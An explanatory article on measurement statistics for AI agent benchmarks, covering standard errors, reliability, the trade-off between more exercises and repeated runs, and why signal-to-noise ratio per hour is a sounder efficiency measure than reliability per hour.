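# Reliability and test time in behavioural tests of AI agents

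## What a test score estimates, and why fewer exercises mean more random error

A behavioural test scores an AI agent by what it does on a set of exercises. An agent here is any program that acts in steps towards a goal, such as a poker program or a language model that edits files and runs commands. An exercise is one task, game or environment, and a run is one attempt by one agent at one exercise. The tester looks only at the results, which Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, calls black-box evaluation. In white-box evaluation, researchers analyse the algorithm itself. He saw black-box evaluation becoming more common as AI systems grew too complex to analyse.

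Every run takes computing time or money. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) cites an estimate of more than 4,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or over $10,000 in fees, for putting one language model through HELM, a large collection of language tests. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran agents on programming tasks 60,000 times, using 25.58 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 426,000 per run. Testers would therefore like to run fewer exercises. Doing so usually makes the score less precise, so it scatters more around the right value, but it does not make the score systematically too high or too low. This follows from a short piece of arithmetic and holds only if the assumptions behind it do.

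### From a class of exercises to a score

Suppose a tester wants to know how well an agent solves mazes. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses this example and describes each maze by a few parameters, such as its width, height, wall layout and goal position. There are endlessly many mazes, so the tester also has to decide how likely each one is to come up. A test full of tiny mazes measures something different from a test full of huge ones. Each run gets a score, for instance 1 if the agent reaches the goal within the time limit and 0 if it does not.

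The same agent may succeed at a maze on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday, because many agents make random choices. What characterises the agent on one maze is therefore its expected result, meaning the average over an unlimited number of runs. Hernández-Orallo writes M for the class of exercises, p(μ) for the probability of drawing exercise μ, and R(π, μ) for the result of agent π on it. The quantity that the tester wants is

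Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)],

where E stands for the expected value and the sum runs over all exercises in M. In words, it is the agent's expected result on each exercise, weighted by how often that exercise comes up. Nobody ever observes Φ. A test score is an average over a limited number of runs on a limited number of exercises, and it estimates Φ with some error.

### Bias, variance and reliability

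If a tester repeated the whole test many times, with new exercises and new runs each time, the scores would differ. The bias of the test is the gap between the average of those scores and Φ. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their own average, and its square root, the standard error, expresses the same scatter in the units of the score. Adding exercises reduces the variance but not the bias. Repetition also doesn't remove the effect of a fault common to all runs, such as a defect in the scaffold (the software that gives a language model its tools and carries out its actions).

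Reliability concerns a group of agents. It is the share of the variation in their scores that reflects real differences between them:

reliability = variance of real differences / (variance of real differences + variance of error).

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between agents rather than random error. It runs from 0, where the scores are pure noise, to 1, where they contain no noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance from real differences divided by the variance from random error, which equals reliability / (1 − reliability). *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) computes reliability under its statistical name, intraclass correlation, to separate real differences between agent configurations from run-to-run noise. The paper does this separately for each task, because mixing raw scores from several tasks would count differences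 between tasks as differences between agents and inflate the figure.

The same test is less reliable for agents whose true scores are closer together, because the same amount of error makes them harder to tell apart. With a standard error of 5 points, reliability is 0.8 if the agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points (100 / (100 + 25)), but only 0.5 if the standard deviation is 5 points (25 / (25 + 25)).

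### Why a random subset gives the right answer on average

Take a benchmark with N exercises and let x₁, x₂, …, x_N be the agent's expected results on them. The tester picks n exercises at random, so that each has the same chance, n/N, of selection. The expected value of the subset's mean is

(1/n) · Σ (n/N) · xᵢ = (1/N) · Σ xᵢ,

which is the mean over the whole benchmark. The n cancels, so the result holds for any size of subset. Even a single random exercise gives an unbiased score, though a nearly useless one. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the same fact to runs as well as exercises: if a tester samples uniformly from the full grid of task–run pairs, the sample mean is again unbiased.

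A score has more random error when it is based on fewer exercises. If one result has variance σ², the sum of n independent results has variance nσ². The score is that sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n², so the score has variance σ²/n and standard error σ/√n. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out these textbook formulas for language-model testing at a time when most developers published scores without error bars. For exercises that an agent either solves or fails, a score s has a standard error of √(s(1−s)/n), and the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval.

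If an agent solves 60% of tasks, the standard error with 500 tasks is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points, and the 95% margin is about ±4 points. With 50 tasks, the margin is about ±14 points. The last column of the table gives the reliability of such a test for a group of agents near that level, assuming their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each agent gets its own random draw of tasks.

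| Tasks | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | ±13.6 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 3.5 | ±6.8 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.3 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | ±2.1 | 0.99 |

Halving the error takes four times as many runs, as the steps from 50 to 200 and from 500 to 2,000 show. By the same rule, removing nine tenths of the tasks multiplies the error by only √10, or about 3.2, which helps anyone with a tight budget.

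Measured scatter agrees with the formula. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used the public results of 129 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which agents repair real faults in 12 Python software projects and automated tests check the repairs. Across repeated random draws of 40 tasks, the scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The formula gives 7.7 points for an agent at 60%, or 7.4 after a finite-pool correction, which multiplies the variance by 1 − n/N (here 1 − 40/500) because drawing without repeats leaves fewer tasks unseen.

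Miller's interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that this usually produces error bars that are too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is most obvious at the ends of the scale, where an agent that solves all 50 tasks gets a margin of zero, and does far less harm near 60%.

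The formula also assumes that the n exercises are independent, but benchmarks often contain families of near-copies. Qiu tested the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated by filling templates in different ways. Scores on 100 problems scattered by 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The bias stayed under 0.7 points, so the extra scatter is random error that the formula doesn't predict. If exercises from one family have correlation ρ and the tester takes m from each family, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Miller had already recommended an adjustment for such families and found that it could triple the standard error. Qiu also checked whether earlier results can predict the loss of precision before anyone runs the test. For a typical agent on SWE-bench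 Verified, they predict it to within a few percent, provided that the tasks come from at least two projects and the calculation includes the finite-pool correction. The loss there is modest, with 40 tasks from two projects giving about the same precision as 26 random ones.

### Many exercises, or many runs of each

A score from one run per exercise contains two kinds of chance. The tester might have drawn easier or harder exercises, and the agent might have been lucky or unlucky on the ones it got. Write σ²_B for the variance between exercises, meaning how much the agent's expected result differs from one exercise to the next, and σ²_W for the variance within an exercise, meaning how much its results differ between runs of the same one. With n exercises and k runs of each, the variance of the score is

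σ²_B/n + σ²_W/(nk).

Adding exercises shrinks both terms, while adding runs per exercise shrinks only the second. When each exercise is scored as either solved or failed, the two variances add up to s(1−s), so the ±4 and ±14 points in the example already include the random variation between runs of the same exercise.

Miller illustrated the split with an imaginary benchmark on which the agent's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across exercises. Within-exercise luck then makes up two thirds of the variance, which unlimited repetition would remove. On real benchmarks, the chances tend to lie closer to 0 or 1. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models 99 recent programming problems, five times each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition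 could have removed only about a quarter of the variance. However, these problems required single answers, without the long chains of actions in which an agent can go wrong.

Among agents the picture varies a lot. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested an agent that operates a computer, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) a small coding agent, and *AgentLens* (2026) a coding agent built on a mid-range language model:

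| Source | Exercises | Runs of each | Solved every time | Never solved | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cua-speedrun* | 50 | 5 | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | 128 | 8 | 10 | 83 | 35 |
| *AgentLens* | 32 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 16 |

An agent gets the same result every time on exercises far below or far above its ability, but chance determines its results on the exercises in between. In the middle row, chance accounts for 34% of the variance. The last row has many mixed results partly because the testers picked a model they expected to be inconsistent.

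Bjarnason and colleagues' runs allow a similar estimate. They ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and settings on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times. Since the tasks stayed the same, any scatter in a combination's totals came from luck within tasks. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across combinations. Squaring a combination's standard deviation, expressed as a proportion, and multiplying by 500 gives σ²_W. This is about a quarter of s(1−s) for a combination that solved 63.5% of tasks with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and about half for one that solved 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. These shares are rough because each standard deviation is estimated from only ten totals.

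Miller advised against trying to remove random error by turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each next token, because this changes the system under test. Bjarnason and colleagues' results support his advice. When they set the temperature to zero, one of their agents fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, and its scores still varied by 1.0 point from run to run, the same as before. A tester who did this to reduce the number of repeats would have added a bias of 11 points and still needed as many repeats.

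If every run takes the same time and new exercises take no time to create, the best plan is to run many exercises once each. For n exercises run k times each, with the total T = nk fixed, the variance is (kσ²_B + σ²_W)/T, which grows with k. In Zhou and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its runs, with σ²_B = 0.188 and σ²_W = 0.054. One run on each of 99 problems gives a standard error of 5.0 points, and five runs on each reduce it to 4.5. Using the same 495 runs on 495 different problems of the same kind would reduce it to 2.2.

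New exercises are seldom free, however. Somebody has to write each one, check that it has a solution and build the environment in which the agent will act. Let this set-up cost be a per exercise and the cost of a run be c, so that a budget C pays for n = C/(a + ck) exercises. The variance becomes

(1/C) · (a + ck) · (σ²_B + σ²_W/k).

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on k: ckσ²_B, which rises with k, and aσ²_W/k, which falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

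k = √(aσ²_W / (cσ²_B)).

Repeating exercises is most worthwhile when exercises are expensive, runs are inexpensive and the agent's results vary a lot between runs of the same exercise. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) credits this rule to Cochran's 1977 work on sampling, and medical researchers use it to decide how many measurements to take from each patient. In an example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, a patient costs 60 units and a measurement 10, and the formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per patient. A study of the required precision then costs 12,180 units with one measurement per patient, 8,640 with three, 8,400 with four and 9,660 with eight. The total cost changes little near its minimum, so a rough estimate of the patient and measurement costs is good enough.

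With the variances that Zhou and colleagues measured, the best number of runs per problem, k, passes 1 once a problem costs as much as 3.5 runs. Since k must be a whole number, two runs beat one only when a problem costs more than about seven runs. Zhou and colleagues made five runs per problem, which would be ideal if a problem cost as much as 88 runs. If an agent's two variances are about equal, the formula reduces to √(a/c), so a tester who pays four times as much for an exercise as for a run should run each exercise twice.

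A few repeats are worthwhile even where the formula recommends one run, because the tester needs them to estimate σ²_W. Without that estimate, the tester also cannot say how precisely the score measures performance on these particular exercises. Zhou and colleagues show that if a tester treats 99 problems with five runs each as 495 independent results, the interval is about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for conclusions about the 99 themselves. A tester may legitimately want either kind of conclusion. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving-theory test with published questions, where only those questions matter. Most tests of AI agents are meant to measure a more general ability, so even the full 500 tasks are a sample.

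Repeats also matter more when the tester wants to compare two agents than when the aim is an absolute score. If both agents face the same exercises, a lucky draw of easy ones lifts both scores, so much of the variance between exercises cancels out of the difference, but the variance between runs does not. Wang compared many pairs of language models on several benchmarks and found that variation between runs usually made up most of the remaining variance, though at low temperatures it can be the smaller part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, giving both models the same problems cut the typical standard error of the difference from 6 points to 4, and averaging over many runs cut it further to between 1 and 2. One run on each of many exercises is still the better design for measuring differences, as long as new exercises take no extra time or money. Once every exercise in the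 benchmark has been used, only repeats can reduce the random error further, and the square law applies to them too. At the median scatter of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real gain of 2 points takes about 9 passes through the 500 tasks for each agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36.

### What "cost" means

Saving computation, time or money does not necessarily save the other two. Computation is the total machine time of all runs. Real time is the number of hours until the score is known, and a tester can shorten it by doing runs in parallel. Five hundred half-hour runs use 250 machine-hours, but fifty machines can finish them in five hours. However many machines are used, testing takes at least as long as the longest run. The financial cost is the price of the computation plus the wages of the people who write exercises or grade answers. *The Implementation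 Lottery* measures computation as the sum of recorded running times, and notes that calculating elapsed time with parallel runs and financial cost would require further data on scheduling and prices.

Test time can mean computation or hours on the clock, and a ratio of reliability to test time can favour different tests depending on which is meant. A laboratory with 500 idle machines that drops half of its exercises saves half the computation, but it finishes no sooner unless the slowest exercises are among those dropped. An adaptive test, which chooses each exercise based on earlier results, can use fewer exercises but has to run them one after another.

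### When saving time does add bias

The proof that a subset's score is unbiased depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail: the exercises are drawn at random with equal chances, all runs are complete, and the score is a plain mean.

If the exercises do not come from such a draw, the score is biased towards whatever the selection favours. Scores on Qiu's 40-task samples were 3 to 4 points too low when he first picked software projects with equal probability and then picked tasks within them, because this overrepresents small projects. Reweighting the results by difficulty removed most of this bias. Truncation, or stopping runs at a limit on steps, tokens or minutes, turns late successes into failures, most often for slow agents. The expected values of medians, maxima and fitted curves can also change with the number of exercises. For example, the best of 50 results is on average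 lower than the best of 500.

A bias of 3 or 4 points is easy to overlook in a sample of 40 tasks, where chance alone moves the score by about 7 points. In a test with 500 tasks, the same bias would be larger than the standard error of 2.2 points, and adding more tasks would not reduce the bias.

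## Dividing reliability by test time: how the ratio works and where it misleads

When a tester is choosing between two tests, often one gives more reliable scores and the other takes less time. An efficiency ratio lets the tester compare them on a single number by dividing some measure of reliability by test time. If that measure is reliability itself, short tests get higher ratios almost regardless of their quality. Dividing the signal-to-noise ratio by time avoids this problem and, under a few conditions, ranks tests correctly whatever their length.

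### Where the ratio comes from

Psychologists who build tests for people treat economy as a secondary quality of a good test. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), a paper on measuring the personality of chatbots, follows a standard textbook in listing objectivity, reliability and validity as the core criteria and "test economy or efficiency" as one of several further criteria. Validity means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

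Efficiency is more prominent in universal psychometrics, which aims to measure the cognitive abilities of humans, animals, machines and groups of them within one framework. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda proposed the field in a technical report, *Measuring Cognitive Abilities of Machines, Humans and Non-Human Animals* (2012), and then in an article, *Universal psychometrics* (2014). In *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo asked how "validity, reliability and efficiency" change when testers adapt a test to more kinds of subject. They concluded that the less a tester knows about a subject, the less reliable and efficient the test will be, and probably the less valid. They gave no formula for efficiency. Hernández-Orallo gave none either in his summary of *Universal Tests*, a chapter of his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). He wrote there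 that universal tests are "very inefficient" for subjects about which testers already have some information.

The formula appears in related work on social intelligence, meaning how well an agent performs in environments that contain other agents. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, defined

efficiency = reliability / time,

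where time is the average duration of the test, either in real time or in computational steps. They repeated the definition in a shorter paper, *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (2015).

By reliability they meant how close a score comes to the true value, not the share of the variation between agents that is real. They started from the mean squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance, and suggested converting it to a number between 0 and 1 with a decreasing function such as e^(−error). Because the true value is usually unknown, they proposed estimating it from a large sample of exercises and comparing short tests with that estimate. They then examined several games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Pac-Man, but judged efficiency there only qualitatively and didn't calculate the ratio.

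Both papers describe a trade-off between reliability and efficiency. An endless test would have no error, and any shortening lowers reliability, mostly by raising variance if the tester samples the exercises properly. The ratio is meant to weigh that loss against the time saved, and whether it does so correctly depends on how reliability changes with test length.

### Why the simple ratio favours short tests

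Suppose test A takes 60 minutes and has a reliability of 0.90, while test B takes 10 minutes and has a reliability of 0.50. Reliability per hour is 0.9 for A and 3.0 for B, so B looks more than three times as efficient. But a tester with an hour available could extend B to 60 minutes by adding exercises of the same kind. To choose between the tests, the tester needs to know how reliable the longer version of B would be.

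Spearman and Brown separately published the answer in 1910. Let T be the variance of the real differences between agents and E the variance of the random error, so that the reliability is ρ = T/(T + E). A test k times as long has k equivalent parts, and its score is their average. The real differences stay the same, but averaging k independent errors cuts the error variance to E/k. The new reliability is therefore

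T / (T + E/k) = kT / (kT + E).

Dividing the top and bottom by T + E turns T into ρ and E into 1 − ρ, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the longer test = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For B, k is 6 and ρ is 0.50, so the extended test has a reliability of 3/3.5, or 0.857. That is lower than A's reliability for the same hour of testing, so choosing by the simple ratio gives the wrong test.

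The formula also works for shortening, with k below 1. Cutting A to half an hour lowers its reliability to 0.818 but raises its ratio from 0.9 to 1.64 per hour. A has not improved, since it has half as many exercises and they are no better than before.

The reason becomes clear from writing the reliability as a function of time. If a test gains r units of signal-to-noise ratio per hour, its reliability after t hours is rt/(1 + rt), and dividing by t leaves

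reliability / time = r / (1 + rt).

The ratio falls steadily as t grows, because each added exercise takes as much time as the one before but raises reliability by less. A tester who keeps shortening a test until the ratio stops rising will therefore shorten it to nothing. Reliability also cannot exceed 1, so even a perfectly reliable one-hour test has a ratio of only 1.0 per hour, a third of B's, although B's scores are half noise.

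The effect is large for realistic tests of agents. In the earlier example of agents that solve about 60% of tasks, reliability rose from 0.68 with 50 tasks to 0.99 with 2,000. The 50-task version is about 27 times as efficient by the simple ratio, although the two versions differ only in length.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's example function, e^(−error), has a similar problem, and its result also depends on the units of the score. Take an unbiased test of an agent that solves 60% of tasks. If the score is a proportion between 0 and 1, a single task gives a mean squared error of 0.24 and a reliability of e^(−0.24), or 0.79. A hundred tasks give a reliability of 0.998. The single-task test therefore has about 79 times as much reliability per task, and any longer test has a lower ratio than the single-task test. If the tester records the same score in percentage points, every squared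 error is 10,000 times as large, and the ratio peaks at 2,400 tasks. The choice of units shouldn't affect how many tasks a tester runs. The function was only an illustration, but a tester who wants to use it first has to decide how large an error counts as serious.

### Signal-to-noise ratio per hour

The remedy is to divide the signal-to-noise ratio, T/E, by test time, because T/E grows in proportion to time. Making a test k times as long divides E by k and so multiplies T/E by k. Test time also grows by a factor of k, so T/E divided by time stays the same.

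In terms of reliability, the signal-to-noise ratio is ρ/(1 − ρ). Test A has 0.90/0.10 = 9 in one hour, or 9 per hour. Test B has 0.50/0.50 = 1 in ten minutes, or 6 per hour. A is thus the better test by a factor of 1.5, and it stays better by that factor however long each of them runs:

| Length | Reliability of A | Reliability of B | Reliability per hour, A | Reliability per hour, B | Signal-to-noise per hour, A | Signal-to-noise per hour, B |
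|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.60 | 0.50 | 3.60 | 3.00 | 9 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 0.82 | 0.75 | 1.64 | 1.50 | 9 | 6 |
| 60 minutes | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 9 | 6 |
| 120 minutes | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 9 | 6 |

Within each row, the simple ratio also ranks A first. It misleads only when the tests differ in length, which is when a tester most needs a ratio.

This constancy requires the added exercises to be equivalent to the old ones and their errors to be independent. Errors from a shared fault, such as a defective scaffold, are not independent. The exercises are not equivalent if agents change during the test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warned that a very long test can train the agent it is supposed to measure, but noted that testers can avoid this with some artificial agents by resetting them between exercises.

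The signal-to-noise ratio is also sensitive to small errors in a high reliability. If the tester knows both reliabilities only to within 0.03, test A's ratio could be anywhere from 6.7 per hour (at a reliability of 0.87) to 13.3 (at 0.93), and test B's anywhere from 5.3 to 6.8. These ranges overlap slightly, so the ordering of A and B is less certain than it appears from the figures 9 and 6. A tester who estimates reliability from a dozen agents will often have a margin of error wider than 0.03.

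Researchers who run computer simulations arrived at almost the same measure by another route. In a Monte Carlo simulation, they estimate a quantity by averaging many random trials. If one trial has variance σ² and costs c, a budget C pays for C/c trials, and the average has variance σ²c/C. The best method is the one with the smallest product of variance and cost, whatever the budget. Hammersley and Handscomb, in their textbook *Monte Carlo Methods* (1964), accordingly measured efficiency as

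1 / (variance × cost).

Glynn and Whitt, in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators* (1992), worked out when this holds if trial times vary unpredictably. For large time budgets, the average time per trial replaces c. This is useful for AI agents, because one run may end after three steps and the next after three hundred.

If two tests measure the same quantity on the same scale, T, the variance between agents, is the same for both. Signal-to-noise ratio per hour is then T multiplied by 1/(error variance × hours), so it ranks the tests in the same order as 1/(error variance × hours) alone. With a standard deviation of 10 points between agents, test A has an error variance of 11.1 after an hour and test B has 100 after ten minutes. Multiplying each error variance by the test's length in hours gives 11.1 for A and 16.7 for B, so A is again better by a factor of 1.5.

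When tests use different scales, 1/(variance × time) and the signal-to-noise ratio can disagree about which test is more efficient, and the signal-to-noise ratio is then safer for comparing agents. Suppose a group of agents solves about 4% of a very hard set of tasks, with a standard deviation of 1 point between agents, and about 60% of a moderate set, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each task takes the same time. A single result has a variance of 0.038 on the hard set and 0.24 on the moderate set, so the hard set looks about six times as efficient by 1/(variance × time), mainly because nearly all its results are failures and therefore vary little. The signal-to-noise ratio per task is 0.0026 on the hard set and 0.042 on the moderate set, so the moderate set is 16 times as efficient for telling these agents apart.

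### Comparing tests at equal time or equal reliability

A tester can also do without a ratio. One way is to fix the time and compare the reliabilities that the tests achieve within it. The other is to fix the reliability and compare the times that the tests need. With signal-to-noise ratio r per hour, a test reaches a target reliability ρ* after

t = (1/r) · ρ*/(1 − ρ*) hours.

A reliability of 0.80 requires a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, so A needs 27 minutes and B needs 40. For a reliability of 0.90, A needs 60 minutes and B needs 90.

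People often cite 0.80 as a target for reliability. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), which examines software for screening job applicants, notes that the psychometricians Nunnally and Bernstein considered 0.80 appropriate for comparing groups and treated decisions about individuals separately. It may be too low for someone who has to pick one agent for deployment, in which case the relevant test time is the time needed to reach a higher target. Any test that follows the Spearman–Brown formula takes 4.75 times as long to reach 0.95 as to reach 0.80.

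Educational testing has used both comparisons for decades. *Assessing professional competence* (Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) compares ways of examining doctors and medical students at equal testing times. The second column below gives some of its reliability estimates for one hour of testing. The other two columns follow from the formulas above.

| Form of examination | Reliability after 1 hour | Signal-to-noise ratio per hour | Hours to reach 0.80 |
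|---|---|---|---|
| Short observed encounters with patients | 0.73 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.62 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Long examination of a patient | 0.60 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Oral examination | 0.50 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Written patient-management problems | 0.36 | 0.6 | 7.1 |

After eight hours, their estimates ranged from 0.82 for patient-management problems to 0.96 for short observed encounters, in line with the Spearman–Brown formula. They concluded that no examination format is inherently reliable or unreliable, and that any format can become reliable if the candidate faces enough different cases. Patient-management problems, in which a candidate works through one simulated case step by step, are less reliable for the same test time because each takes a long time and success on one case predicts little about the next. Long multi-step tasks for AI agents share at least the first of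 these properties.

In *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Test Scores* (1993), Wainer and Thissen compared costs at equal reliability in the Advanced Placement examinations, which American school pupils take for university credit and which combine multiple-choice questions with written answers. They estimated that marking ten written answers cost about $30, while marking enough multiple-choice questions for the same reliability cost about one cent. In *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items on Two Achievement Tests* (1994), Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer applied the Spearman–Brown formula to the chemistry examination and found that 75 minutes of multiple-choice questions were as reliable as 185 minutes of written ones. Multiple choice is therefore about 2.5 times as efficient in pupils' time and thousands of times as efficient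 in marking costs, so reporting only one of these figures would give a very incomplete comparison.

### How much one exercise contributes

The same reasoning applies to a single exercise. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *From Tasks to Tests*, recommends choosing exercises that maximise the information they give about the subject, by considering their diversity, their difficulty and how well they separate stronger from weaker subjects. For exercises that an agent either solves or fails, a common model gives the chance of success as

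p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the agent's ability, b is the exercise's difficulty and a describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one result narrows down θ, is then

I = a²p(1 − p).

An exercise gives the most information about an agent's ability when the agent has an even chance of success, and almost none when success or failure is nearly certain. The information from independent exercises adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is about one divided by the square root of the total. For agents of similar ability, the signal-to-noise ratio is the total information multiplied by the variance of their abilities. Each exercise therefore adds its own share to the ratio, and its efficiency is that share divided by the time the exercise takes.

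If a = 1 and an agent has a 50% chance of success on a half-hour exercise and a 90% chance on a five-minute one, the long exercise gives 0.25 units of information and the short one gives 0.09. But per hour, the long one gives 0.50 units and the short one gives 1.08. In two hours, the tester could run four exercises like the long one, with a standard error of 1.0, or 24 like the short one, with a standard error of 0.68.

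Adaptive tests can apply this rule after every answer. They usually pick the next question that gives the most information at the current estimate of the candidate's ability. In *Utilizing Response Time Distributions for Item Selection in CAT* (2012), Fan, Wang, Chang and Douglas divided that information by the candidate's expected time on the question. In their simulations, this shortened the test considerably with little loss of precision. It also overused a small group of quick, informative questions, so they combined it with a method that spreads the choices over the question bank. Overusing a few tasks is also a concern when testing AI agents, since those tasks are more likely to leak into training data. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Efficiency* treats selecting items by Fisher information as a way to design AI benchmarks and includes contamination, cost and time among the practical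 constraints.

In games and other interactive exercises, much of the running time may produce no information. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo noted that efficiency suffers if an environment hardly responds to the agent's actions, or if it takes many actions to change the reward. Efficiency also suffers when the opponents are much too strong or too weak, or when the agent reaches a state where nothing it does matters. An agent that loses its only key on the second step of a 1,000-step game goes on using computing time for the other 998. If the rules make the final score certain at that point, the tester can stop the run without the bias that truncation usually adds.

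### Which agents the ratio applies to

A test is more reliable for a varied group of agents than for a group of similar ones, so its efficiency ratio also depends on the group. Doubling the standard deviation of the agents' true scores quadruples the signal-to-noise ratio at every test length.

A comparison is therefore unfair if the figures come from different groups. Suppose one laboratory measured A's 9 per hour on agents whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and another measured B's 6 per hour on agents with a standard deviation of 5 points on the same scale. B would have reached 24 per hour with the first laboratory's agents, compared with A's 9. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth's table has this weakness because its estimates come from separate studies with different candidates. Large differences in the table, such as 0.73 versus 0.36, are more trustworthy than small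 ones, such as 0.62 versus 0.60.

Running both tests on the same agents removes this problem for those agents, but the tests may still rank in the opposite order for another group. In the previous example, the five-minute exercise gives about twice as much information per hour as the half-hour one. For a stronger agent with a 90% chance of passing the half-hour exercise, the same model gives a 98.8% chance of passing the short one. The long exercise then yields 0.18 units of information per hour and the short one 0.14. As agents improve, quick exercises can go from the best use of a tester's time to nearly useless, even though they still take little time to run.

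Developers who publish an efficiency ratio should name the agents they tested and give the range of their scores. A leaderboard with ten old and ten new models may show excellent reliability after a few minutes of testing, because nearly any exercise separates the old models from the new. Someone choosing among the three best models needs a ratio calculated from models whose scores are about as close together as those of the top three.

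### Set-up time and parallel runs

Signal-to-noise ratio per hour stays constant only if lengthening a test increases all of its time in proportion. Time spent preparing each exercise meets this condition. But if some preparation happens only once per test, such as connecting a new agent to the scaffold and checking that its tools work, the ratio rises as the test gets longer.

Suppose test A's signal-to-noise ratio rises by 9 per hour of running, after 20 minutes of preparation, while test B's rises by 6 per hour and needs no preparation. With half an hour in total, A has only ten minutes left for exercises and reaches a reliability of 0.60, against 0.75 for B. At one hour, both reach 0.86. At two hours, A is ahead with 0.94 against 0.92. Which test is more efficient depends on the total time available, so the tester has to compare them at that time.

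Universal tests need a lot of this kind of set-up time. In Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's procedure, the tester does not know in advance how fast the subject can react or at what resolution it takes in information, so the test tries different settings to find those at which the subject does best. Results at unsuitable settings contribute little to the estimate of its ability. Hernández-Orallo compares specialised tests to thermometers, because measuring a person's temperature and a volcano's requires different instruments. A tester who already knows that an agent reads text and runs commands can skip the search and start with the exercises.

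Parallel running makes the choice between computation and real time decisive. Imagine an adaptive test that reaches a signal-to-noise ratio of 9 with 30 runs of ten minutes each, one after another, and a fixed test that needs 60 such runs for the same result but can do them all at once on 60 machines:

| | Adaptive test | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 5 machine-hours | 10 machine-hours |
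| Real time | 5 hours | 10 minutes |
| Signal-to-noise ratio per machine-hour | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio per hour of real time | 1.8 | 54 |

The adaptive test is twice as efficient as the fixed test when time is measured in computation, but the fixed test is 30 times as efficient as the adaptive one when it is measured in real time. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's definition allows either measure, so a tester using it must state which one.

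When test time is measured in real time, the ratio depends on the laboratory's machines as well as the test. With 120 machines, the tester could double the fixed test to 120 runs, still finish in ten minutes, and raise the ratio from 54 to 108 per hour. Computation is the better denominator for a published comparison between tests because it varies much less between laboratories. Real time is better for a team that must decide by the evening whether a new version of its agent works.

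### Bias and validity

A test can have a high signal-to-noise ratio per hour and still give every agent the wrong score. If a strict time limit lowers all scores by 10 points, the differences between agents and the reliability of the scores stay the same. The signal-to-noise ratio per hour rises because the test is shorter. This may be acceptable for ranking agents, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how many tasks an agent can solve.

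Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's measure has an advantage here, because mean squared error includes bias. A tester can also include bias in the Monte Carlo formula by replacing the variance with the mean squared error, but the result then depends on test length again. For an agent that solves 60% of tasks, a sample of 40 tasks has a variance of 60 squared percentage points, and a bias of 3 percentage points adds 9. With 400 tasks, the variance falls to 6, but the bias still adds 9. The error multiplied by the number of tasks rises from 2,760 to 6,000, so the longer test looks less than half as efficient, even though its scores are closer to the truth. When bias is present, comparing the total errors of two tests at equal time is safer.

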